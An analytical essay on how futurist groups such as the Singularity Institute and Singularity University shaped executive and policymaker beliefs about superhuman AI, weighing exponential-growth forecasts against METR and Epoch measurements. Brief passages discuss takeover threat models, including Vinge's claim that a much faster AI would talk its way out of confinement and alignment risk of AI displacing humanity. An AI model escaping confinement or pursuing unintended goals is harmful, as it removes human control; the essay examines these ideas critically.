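# How futurist movements shaped elite and policymaker beliefs about advanced AI

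## The movements, their split over AI risk, and how influence can be tested

Futurist movements are organised groups that predict and promote radical technological change. From the late 1980s, a handful of them, most with roots in California, told executives, investors and public officials that machines would surpass human intelligence within decades. Their members started journals, mailing lists, conferences, a research institute and a school for business leaders. Some of the same people later became the best-known people warning that such machines could kill everyone. Both admirers and critics of the futurists credit them with part of the vast investment and legislative attention that AI now receives. Judging the movements' influence requires knowing who they were, what they believed, and how separate they ever were from one another.

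### The ideas

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of the body and mind. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces the word to the biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1957 wanted a name for the belief that humanity could transcend itself as a species. Huxley's essay calls for "techniques of spiritual development" and leaves technology aside, as the anthropologist Farman notes in *Transhumanism* (2022). Technology became part of transhumanism later, through science fiction, cybernetics and cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them.

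The singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, usually driven by superhuman AI, becomes too fast to foresee or control. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in 1958, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating progress. The statistician I. J. Good supplied the argument for AI's central role in 1965. He imagined a machine that outdoes any human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after.

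A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Good explained how one might arise from machines only slightly better than people, but his reasoning leaves open how quickly this would happen. The writer Kevin Kelly argued that there is a limit to how fast research can go, because some experiments, such as those on human ageing, have to wait for biological processes in cells. Michael Anissimov, then at the Singularity Institute, a Californian AI nonprofit, replied that a smarter mind would need fewer experiments and could run many at once. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) summarised the exchange for supporters. Bostrom reported in 2005 that some transhumanists thought a singularity likely, while others expected no sudden change from AI.

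The word "singularity" also had more than one meaning, and Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute, sorted its uses into three schools. "Accelerating Change" includes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns holds that technologies taken together improve exponentially. "Event Horizon" stresses that nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours would do, and "Intelligence Explosion" is Good's feedback loop. A listener could accept one and reject the others, so a politician who speaks of "the singularity" may not hold anyone's full doctrine.

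Alignment risk is the danger that a capable AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot correct. Such a system could do harm without malice. The Singularity Institute told its supporters in 2012 that an advanced AI might displace humanity as a side effect of using up resources people need to live, such as oxygen or physical space.

### Five organisations

Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded the Foresight Institute, the oldest of the groups, in 1986. Drexler was a pioneer of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, and the institute was for scientists and technologists who wanted to develop such technologies for the general good. Its gatherings also drew AI enthusiasts.

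The Extropians were more of a subculture. The philosopher Max More and the legal scholar Tom Bell formed the Extropy Institute in 1990, two years after Bell coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. They wanted a philosophy for transhumanism and a culture of activists to bring it to the public. The institute published a journal, held five conferences and ran a busy email list for technically minded enthusiasts. Its closing letter, *Next Steps*, issued under a 2006 strategic plan, declared the mission "essentially completed". The main idea it handed on was the Proactionary Principle, which favours the freedom to innovate over precaution.

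The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In *Announcement*, Bostrom (1998) gave its purpose as turning transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline" and promised to raise awareness of the risks of new technologies as well as the benefits. According to the Transhumanism Wiki, the association also sought recognition in public policy. It later took the name Humanity Plus, or Humanity+. Bostrom posted the announcement to the Extropians' mailing list in February 1998, and the Extropy Institute carried on for years afterwards, so Farman is wrong that the association grew out of the institute's dissolution.

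Eliezer Yudkowsky, then aged twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000. The institute's tax filings gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It sought help from programmers and wealthy technologists, and in 2005 it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, where more of them lived.

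Singularity University came last and addressed itself to people in power. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it in 2008 on a NASA site in Silicon Valley. In a December 2012 press release, Singularity University (2012) described its mission as educating leaders "in business, science, finance, and government" to use fast-improving technologies, and reported having had students and industry leaders from more than 70 countries since 2009.

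### From hastening AI to fearing it

Much of the AI safety field grew out of the Singularity Institute, which has given conflicting accounts of its origins. In December 2012, it told supporters that it had argued "since our founding in 2000" that self-improving AI was a threat to human survival. Malo Bourgon, chief executive of its successor organisation, MIRI, wrote in January 2024 that the founders first aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and that the organisation turned to the alignment problem around 2003.

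Documents from the time support Bourgon's account. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described how to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself repeatedly until it surpassed people. The target date was 2010, "with 2005 being preferable". Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnological warfare could cause human extinction, and argued that humanity's survival depended on building the AI first. The plan listed what the project needed from society, including rich believers in Silicon Valley, chief executives who did not object to AI, and "no interference from politicians". If governments tried to regulate AI development, Yudkowsky wrote, its supporters should oppose or evade the rules, and might have to move the work to Australia or China.

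The tone had shifted a year later, when Yudkowsky (2001) asked in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* whether a superhuman mind would be benevolent and described design features meant to make it so. This lends some support to the institute's 2012 claim, since it was publishing on the problem within a year of its founding. But Yudkowsky later judged that work half-hearted. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes noticing the problem by 2001 but carrying on at full speed, without truly believing that failure was possible. The decisive change came in late 2002, when Yudkowsky looked back at AI designs from 1997 and worked out what they would have done if built.

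Yudkowsky's new reasoning was roughly that an AI's aims depend on its design, and intelligence alone does not supply good ones. Only a small fraction of the designs a programmer might try would be safe, so a builder who does not know how to find one should not count on luck, but should stop and say "I don't know how to do this yet." Yudkowsky also addressed a standard objection, which Yudkowsky had made before 2002, that if careful people slow down, careless people will get there first. Yudkowsky replied that this takes seriously the chance that a rival will win but ignores the chance of making a fatal mistake oneself. Even the best available project offers no protection if it is not good enough. A reader commented beneath the essay that solving the safety problem would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so whoever tackled safety first would lose the race, a point AI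 companies and their critics still argue about.

Yudkowsky wrote this account six years after the event, and it reads like a conversion story. Two things support it: its starting point matches the plan of 2000, and an organisation gains little by admitting that it once worked towards something it now calls lethal. The institute also did not turn against AI altogether. Creating a friendly AI remained its official purpose until 2007, and it kept looking for a safe way to build one for many years after that.

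### The sale of the name

For a decade after the change of mind, the institute remained part of the futurist movement. It sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005. Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder, matched up to $100,000 of donations to it in the winter of 2005–06. In 2006 the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began at Stanford University. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page describes it as a two-day event with about 25 speakers. Attendance was about 1,000, according to an invitation that the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA circulated for a talk by institute visitors. The invitation described the institute as "a networking center for scientists, entrepreneurs, and investors".

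On 6 December 2012 Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit from the Singularity Institute, along with the "Singularity Institute" brand and the singularity.org web address. The school wanted to expand the conference around its own subjects, from robotics to medicine. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, explained the sale in its newsletter later that month. He wrote that twelve years of movement-building had produced enough supporters, and that it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a team working on friendly AI. The institute had agreed to give up its name to prevent confusion between the two brands, and on 30 January 2013 MIRI (2013) announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

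Neither side gave disagreement over AI risk as a reason for the sale. Press releases about a sale are usually polite, but the institute's newsletter to its own supporters was just as friendly, and the two organisations planned to keep producing the Summit together in some later years. Muehlhauser remarked that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, which suggests that the word no longer described what the institute did. The split thus happened in two stages, with a change of belief in 2002–03 and a division of property in 2012.

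MIRI kept its transhumanist hopes after the sale, but it now wants the work done in a different order. It calls for a stop to AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. In the 2024 strategy update that set out its plan to seek an international halt, MIRI added that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. According to the same update, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another MIRI leader, wanted people to enhance human minds first, perhaps by copying them into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter humans who resulted.

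Futurists and safety advocates are therefore branches of one family. They shared founders, donors and mailing lists, and spoke at the same events. An investor at the 2010 Summit could hear both that superhuman AI would cure disease and that it might end the species. Both messages assume that such AI is coming, so when a safety advocate persuades a senator to worry about superintelligence, the older movement can claim some credit too. The branches disagree about whether to hurry or take care, and comparing them can isolate only the effect of that disagreement. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who criticize both branches, go further and group seven related ideologies under the name TESCREAL.

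### Four tests of influence

Writers often assert that these movements were influential without breaking the claim into parts. *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025) credits Yudkowsky with two decades of "influencing some of the world's most powerful people" and with helping to supply the intellectual underpinnings of the AI industry. Such a claim has four parts: that powerful people encountered the idea, came to believe it, acted on it, and would have acted differently without it.

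Suppose a minister of industry comes into contact with futurist ideas through a three-day course on exponential technology, the teaching term for technologies whose performance or price is said to improve by a constant factor in each period. The minister's stated belief changes from human-level AI being a century away before the course to ten years away after it. The ministry then acts on AI by putting $50 million into a national AI institute in the next budget. Later, a historian finds a draft budget from before the course that already gave the institute $40 million. The course could therefore have added at most $10 million, and less if a neighbouring country announced its own institute in the meantime.

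| Test | Evidence that can satisfy it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Attendance lists, hearing transcripts, letters, dated posts | A movement's plans for whom it hoped to reach |
| Belief | Statements from before and after contact; surveys that question the same people twice | A borrowed phrase in a speech |
| Action | Budgets, statutes, votes, grant and investment records | Announcements with no money or legal force behind them |
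| Difference | Drafts that predate contact; minutes that record reasons; comparison with similar people who had no contact | The order of events; the movement's own claims of credit |

*The Plan to Singularity* discusses Silicon Valley and politicians in detail, but it belongs in the right-hand column of the first row because it records what one young man wanted. Course enrolments and conference attendance can establish only contact. Belief is harder to establish, because people in public life have reasons to sound visionary, and founders and investors who look back on their careers tend to remember an early inspiration more clearly than an early doubt. An idea can also influence someone who doesn't believe it. A fund manager who thinks the singularity is nonsense may still buy shares in AI companies because other investors take it seriously.

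Records document both contact and action in the case of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of it. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a first-person blog post, reports that readers had asked several times about donating to the Singularity Institute, and lists two blogs and a conversation with the institute's president as the writer's only sources of knowledge on the subject. Open Philanthropy gave the institute's successor $500,000 in 2016 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In the six years between the blog post and the first of those grants, AI improved and many other people took up the subject, so the two records cannot settle whether Open Philanthropy would have given the money without the early contact.

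## The argument from exponential growth and what it implies for AI

Futurists base their case for superhuman AI on the claim that computers have improved by a roughly constant factor in each period for decades. If this continues, they argue, computers will overtake human ability on a date that anyone can estimate with simple arithmetic. The historian Henry Adams used the same reasoning before computers existed. He noticed that coal output kept doubling, announced a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, and later predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) counts Adams as an overlooked forerunner of the singularity. It argues that disagreements about AI's future are mostly about history and philosophy, and only secondarily about machines.

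### Vinge's three drivers

Vernor Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the central passage, which opens: "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." Vinge wrote that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. He explained very little about how this would happen. According to Fisher and Severini, he held that nobody could yet predict the technical route and that it was "not important".

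Ten years later, Vinge supplied the missing steps in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The paper, which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, gave three reasons to expect superhuman intelligence soon.

Vinge's argument from acceleration relied on computer hardware, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Largely on that basis, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Estimates of how far hardware still had to go varied widely. At a workshop in August 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could make the shortfall a factor of ten billion. A factor of a thousand is ten doublings, and a factor of ten billion is about 33. If hardware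 doubles every eighteen months, closing the gap would take 15 years on the first estimate and about 50 on the second. A ten-million-fold disagreement about the brain therefore moves the date by only 35 years, which helps explain why people who expect the curve to continue worry so little about not knowing how the brain works.

All of this assumes that the doubling continues, and Vinge described how it might not. If the pessimists were right, he wrote, engineers might be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and the hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would then have very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up".

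Vinge next cited Good's intelligence explosion as a driver of progress and added an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a machine running such experiments much faster would surpass people by as much as people surpass other animals.

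The last driver was competition. Fisher and Severini point out that it was new in 1993 and that it concerned human society, while the others concerned technology. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that forbids the work only ensures that someone else does it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear" of the outcome. This is his boldest claim and the least supported. He cites no case of a ban that governments tried and abandoned, and the paper's only example of a law against thinking machines comes from fiction.

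### Kurzweil's stack of curves

Technologies improve slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as they approach some limit, so their progress follows an S-curve rather than doubling forever. Ray Kurzweil, who also took his argument to Congress, accepts this. In Fisher and Severini's account, his law of accelerating returns holds that as each technology levels off, a successor builds on it and improves faster, so the successive S-curves together form an exponential curve.

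Suppose each technology improves a thousandfold before it stalls, and a successor is ready every ten years. Performance then doubles about every year. If the next successor takes twenty years to arrive, performance doubles only every two years over that period, although no individual technology has performed any worse. The law is therefore a claim about how promptly new inventions arrive. Past inventions arrived in time to keep the curve going, but an engineer cannot infer from that what the next one will be or when it will come.

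Kurzweil bases his confidence on a much broader pattern. He extends the law backwards through human technology, brains and the origin of life to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, and forwards to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge. Eventually, he writes, intelligence will "saturate" the universe. Critics have often called this religion. It also weakens the forecast in a more practical way, because someone has to choose which events go on a graph that runs from the formation of molecules to the microchip, and how to measure "order" on it. The date depends on those choices, so readers who doubt them have no reason to accept it.

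### What thirty doublings prove

A standard classroom example at Singularity University compares ordinary steps with doubling ones. Thirty steps of one metre cover thirty metres, but if each step is twice as long as the one before, thirty steps cover about 1.07 million kilometres (2^30 metres), or some 26 times round the Earth. The arithmetic is correct, and the example is memorable. In a testimonial on the university's home page, Joost Harinck, a director at Deloitte Netherlands, recalls it and says it made him realise there was "a lot more change than I initially thought".

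The example shows what doubling does if it continues, which people do tend to underestimate, but it gives no reason to think that anything will double thirty times. After fifteen steps the walker has covered about 33 kilometres, and after twenty-five, less than one lap of the planet. Nearly all of the distance comes from the final five steps, and in a forecast those are the steps nobody has observed yet.

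Unlike steady doubling, growth along an S-curve has a ceiling. The usual formula for an S-curve that starts at 1 and at first doubles every year is K ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × 2^−t), where K is the ceiling and t is the number of years.

| Years | Doubling without limit | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
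| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

After five years the three columns are within about 3% of one another, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. By year fifteen the unlimited curve is more than thirty times higher than the one that stops at 1,000. Even with excellent data, someone at year five cannot know which curve they are on without a theory of where the limit lies. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the halfway point by only 3.3 years.

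### Modis, Kurzweil and the ceiling

Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, has raised this objection against Kurzweil for years. He argues that anything subject to competition runs into natural limits, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off.

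That reply concedes more than it seems to. If every curve levels off eventually, exponential growth is a temporary stage, and calling it a law adds nothing to a forecast that depends on how long the stage lasts. But the concession only slightly weakens the forecast about AI, because machines could surpass people without improving forever, as long as they pass the human level before their curve flattens. Nothing in Modis's mathematics places the ceiling below that level.

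S-curves have also been an unreliable guide to where growth stops. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet adoption and expected users to level off at around 72% of the population. In the United States the figure is now about 92% and still rising. This is only one forecast, and Modis had offered the number as notional. But internet adoption should have been an easy case, because a share of the population cannot exceed 100%, and he still put the ceiling about twenty points too low. Fisher and Severini criticize both men for fitting one type of curve to very different kinds of history and then treating the fit as an explanation.

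### One premise, three messages

Futurists and their successors have drawn three different lessons for people in power from the prediction that machines will soon outstrip people. Each lesson depends on a further assumption, because the growth curve alone does not determine how to respond.

The abundance message is to adapt and invest, on the assumption that the new machines will remain tools and that early adopters will share in the gains. Peter Diamandis gave a clear version in a 2015 World Economic Forum video, *How exponential technologies will disrupt the world*. His example was Kodak, which had 140,000 employees in 1996 and had invented the digital camera twenty years earlier. It went bankrupt in 2012, the year Facebook bought Instagram, which had 13 employees, for a billion dollars. Diamandis warned executives to watch for their own "Kodak moment" and told entrepreneurs that they could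 solve the world's biggest problems and grow rich doing it.

Diamandis also told his audience that the average computer of 2010 performed 100 billion calculations per second, and that by 2023 a $1,000 machine would perform 10¹⁶, a rate he likened to the human brain's. That is a 100,000-fold gain in thirteen years, or a doubling about every nine months. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, made such forecasts plausible, but it would produce only about a 90-fold gain over the same period, leaving the machine roughly a thousand times too slow.

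The race message is to build advanced AI before anyone else does. It rests on the additional assumption that the winner gains a lasting advantage and that nobody can stop the other competitors. Vinge presented competition as a prediction, but an official can easily take it as advice, because if a ban only lets a rival get there first, the sensible course is to hurry. Fisher and Severini think this makes the belief that advanced AI is inevitable partly self-fulfilling. Governments and companies that hold this belief will spend whatever it takes to reach advanced AI first, and if it does become inevitable, their spending will be much of the reason.

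The catastrophe message is to slow down or solve alignment, and it adds the assumption that a more intelligent system is not automatically controllable. Vinge made this argument too, and he listed the physical extinction of humanity among the possible outcomes. He rejected confinement as a safeguard because a mind that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually talk its way out. He also rejected built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would then favour the dangerous models. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws the same conclusion from recent data ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion). Mowshowitz writes that if the change comes that quickly, it would probably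 kill everyone, and that "We could stop the labs."

All three share this premise, so evidence of fast progress strengthens each of them. One senator may be frightened by a chart that persuades another to fund a larger programme, and the person who shows it to them does not control which happens. The shared premise also makes an official's belief in rapid AI progress poor evidence of which movement influenced them.

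### Did expert surveys carry the premise into respectable company?

By the 2010s, some writers who expected superhuman AI rejected appeals to cosmic destiny. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts to conclude that human-level machine intelligence was likely by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini think the surveys reintroduced the old assumptions. They argue that singularity thinking was so common among AI researchers that polling them probably measured it, and that presenting the result as expert opinion gave it "an air of scientific credibility".

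The people whom Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed cannot be taken to represent AI researchers in general. About 68% of them came from conferences that the two had run. Only 31% of those invited to the more recent survey replied, and people who think the question is silly were presumably less likely to do so. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged the problem.

But Fisher and Severini claim that the dates come from singularity doctrine, which would be a more serious fault than a skewed sample. To show this, they would need to know why the respondents answered as they did. A researcher might well have expected human-level AI by 2050 after watching programs improve in the laboratory. Fisher and Severini also quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote in 2007 that most people in the field were "deeply skeptical" of Kurzweil's outlook. This fits poorly with their account of a profession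 heavily influenced by it.

Müller and Bostrom's results by group allow a rough check. Among participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, the likeliest enthusiasts, the median year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving was 2040. Among the hundred most-cited AI researchers, whom the pollsters did not recruit at a conference, it was 2050. The enthusiasts seem to have pulled the overall date forward by perhaps ten years, but without them it would still have fallen around the middle of the century, and Bostrom's conclusion would have been much the same. Only 29 of the hundred replied, so this is weak evidence, but it counts against the stronger form of the charge. The survey did change how the forecast could be presented, because a minister's adviser could now cite a median without mentioning the Big Bang.

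### The forecasts against current measurements

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. The thirty years in Vinge's headline prediction ended in 2023, though the wider range he gave extends to 2030.

The most widely cited measure of recent progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and METR records how long they take. It then works out the length of task at which a given model succeeds half the time, which is the model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled newcomer two hours. The model itself usually finishes them much sooner.

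The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with just under fourfold a year from 2019 to 2025. Doubling times have therefore become shorter, whereas growth towards a nearby ceiling should make them longer.

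Even forecasters who believed in the trend had trouble keeping up with it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, somewhat above what the long-run trend implied. Within two months, a new model scored about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The uncertainty range for that score was 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. The figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

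No one can tell from these numbers where any ceiling lies. As the table above illustrates, tiny differences in early data produce wildly different limits, which is why METR declines to fit an S-curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier results and checking how well it predicted later ones. One was a "singularity" curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. Three of four measures of AI ability had sped up, and across them the best description was a pair of straight lines, with the line for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, two to three times steeper. (Epoch plotted METR's horizons as logarithms, so a straight line there means steady doubling.) This looks a little like Kurzweil's picture of a new technique taking over from an old one, but it is a single changeover, and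 several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well.

A larger doubt is that the tasks leave out work that calls for judgement. Software and mathematics are unusual in that a computer can check the answer, which lets companies train models by rewarding success automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes METR's trials of judgement tasks. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that on tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work, six leading models all fell short of the standard it expects of its employees.

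Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, thinks the gap between the benchmark and real work is enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every 3.6 months, real work would lag the benchmark by only a year and a half. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the lag will lengthen every month, and dates for superhuman AI that rest on the benchmark will be too early.

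Vinge's second driver, the feedback loop, now has some evidence of its own. METR estimated that AI research at Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect an AI that outperforms the best human research teams to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work. That is well before Kurzweil's mid-2040s and inside Vinge's window.

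Research that runs steadily at twice the speed gets through ten years' work in five, but it does not keep accelerating. An explosion requires the faster research to produce better AI researchers, who raise the speed again by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have little means of checking.

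### AI is not all technology

These measurements cover only AI, and mostly its ability to write code. Kurzweil's law covers all technologies, and the evidence across them is less encouraging. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. The decline appears in research on crop yields, cancer, and computer chips, the last of which were the original model for exponential forecasts. Progress can therefore continue at the old rate only if research effort doubles every 13 years.

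AI could supply that effort, and this is the best argument for linking the two claims. If machines can do the work of scientists, a shortage of scientists no longer holds back medicine or energy. But the link is a prediction about what AI will do, and using a general law of technology to prove it would be circular. Running clinical trials and building power stations also take time that faster thinking does not remove.

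The race and catastrophe messages require only that AI keep improving, and the recent data support them to that extent. In his version of the abundance message, Diamandis also promised executives rapid gains in whatever other technologies their businesses depend on. Even if all of METR's published figures are correct, they give an energy minister no reason to expect batteries to improve on the same schedule.

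## Singularity University and the teaching of executives and officials

Singularity University offered executives and officials a paid course based on the argument from exponential growth. Peter Diamandis, a promoter of private spaceflight, got the idea while reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*, a report on the launch in February 2009. The founders hoped to teach world leaders and chief executives. The school, which grants no degrees, received about 1,200 applications for the 40 places in its first session. Students paid $25,000 each for nine weeks of study at NASA's Ames campus in Silicon Valley.

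For chief executives who could not leave work for nine weeks, the school offered a week-long Executive Program. KQED's *Cutting Edge Technology Taught at Singularity University* describes a class of about 80, at $12,000 each, that included computer hackers, senior Defense Department officials and executives from the largest American companies. A reporter for The Daily Beast's *Singularity University, the Harvard of Silicon Valley, Is Planning for a Robot* observed another course, for which 98 executives from 44 countries had each paid $14,000. Singularity University's *The Singularity Exponential* offered five days for $14,900 to groups of about 80, including government policymakers. By October 2026 the price was $15,900 and the limit was 120 people, according to Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program*, so a full class would pay about $1.9 million.

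The number of people the school has taught is less clear. It says it has more than 15,000 alumni of the Executive Program. In classes of 80 to 120, that would take 125 to 190 courses, or roughly seven to eleven a year since 2009. The current schedule lists one course in October 2026 and the next in spring 2027. Either the school once ran the course far more often, or its total includes people who took other courses.

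### Chapters, summits and made-to-order courses

Companies could also have the school design a course for them. Citi Private Bank's *NextGenFrontiers 2017* (2017) describes one such course, planned for three days that May. The teaching was to begin with half an hour on "Exponentials and Abundance". The business school INSEAD signed a partnership with Singularity University to develop executive courses, and announced AI and machine learning as the first topic.

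Summits reached people who never travelled to California. The school bought the Singularity Summit in 2012, and by early 2018 it and its local partners were holding events under the SingularityU name in Canada, Germany, Denmark and Australia. Rob Nail, the school's chief executive, spoke at RBC, a Canadian bank, in 2017. RBC described the first Canadian summit as a way to advise large firms and governments on disruptive technology, and reported that the school had had 18,000 participants from 111 countries in total.

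DW's *Hyping the future* (2018) paraphrases Stephan Balzer, the organiser of the German summit, as warning managers that companies unable to see exponential change coming would be "among the disrupted, rather than the disruptors". The reporter called the school a cross between a PR agency, a seller of short courses and a business incubator, but also found research that supported part of its teaching. Three researchers at MIT had estimated that 3D printing improved by 29.4% a year, which doubles performance for a given price about every 2.4 years. That rate makes 3D printing an exponential technology by the school's definition, but a savings account that pays 2% interest also grows exponentially, so a manager can learn little from the label alone.

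One of the school's harshest critics came from inside the futurist movement. Nikola Danaylov, who runs a blog and podcast about the singularity, spoke at a meetup the school organised in the Netherlands. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Danaylov (2015) summed up its business model as "Create scarcity to sell abundance". The school taught that information would become free but kept hundreds of its own lecture videos from the public. Volunteers ran its local chapters, but only graduates of its courses could lead one, and head office had to approve local speakers. Danaylov put the price of an event at $250,000 to $500,000. Nail phoned him soon afterwards and said that some of his points were good and others bad, but did not say which.

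Danaylov compared the school unfavourably with Khan Academy and Wikipedia, which teach far more people for free. The criticism is fair, since the school promised to help a billion people. But it matters less for influence over elites, because a minister or a bank chairman can do more with an idea than most readers of an encyclopedia, and a high price probably helped to attract such people. Mail & Guardian reported that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and the astronaut Buzz Aldrin were in the audience at one event. In 2013 Diamandis founded a more exclusive programme, the invitation-only Abundance360, for people interested in exponential and life-extension technologies. It now operates within the school, according to Wikipedia's *Singularity Group*.

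The school's material also spread through consultants. The twelve experts it announced early for October 2026 include Kellie Nuttall, who leads Deloitte's AI and analytics work in Australia, and Carlo van de Weijer, who is a fellow at a Deloitte research centre and advises government ministries. People in such jobs can pass ideas to clients without mentioning where they learned them, which extends the school's reach beyond the people who enrol and makes it harder to trace.

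### What pupils heard about AI

The Daily Beast's reporter, who spent two days in class, gives the fullest account of what executives heard. Diamandis told them that self-driving cars would eliminate all road deaths within a decade, and that AI would soon outperform the best human doctors, design new drugs and make excellent medical care essentially free. He said AI would do the same to law, finance, academia and engineering, and that "everyone's core business will eventually go to zero."

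Diamandis expected mass unemployment to follow. He thought governments would probably recognise the need to share out wealth, perhaps through a minimum income for every citizen. Neil Jacobstein, who taught AI and nanotechnology, also argued for a basic income and asked the class not to "read that as socialism". The executives' most popular questions were how people could stay relevant and whether inequality would persist. Diamandis answered that companies should bring in "half a dozen 23-year-olds", and that the future would contain "super-haves and haves" instead of haves and have-nots. In the same lecture he mentioned a clinic he was involved with that charged $25,000 for eight hours of tests and analysis, and several listeners expressed interest.

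Participants therefore heard that AI would be enormously powerful and would disrupt their lives, but much less about whether anyone could control it. The reporter writes that Kurzweil and Diamandis took Nick Bostrom's catastrophic scenarios seriously, but reports no remarks about them from the lectures. The sessions during those two days covered cryptocurrencies, AI, robotics, 3D printing, health care and nanotechnology. Because the reporter attended only two days of the week and may have missed a relevant lecture, the account is good evidence of what the program emphasized but weaker evidence that it left the subject out.

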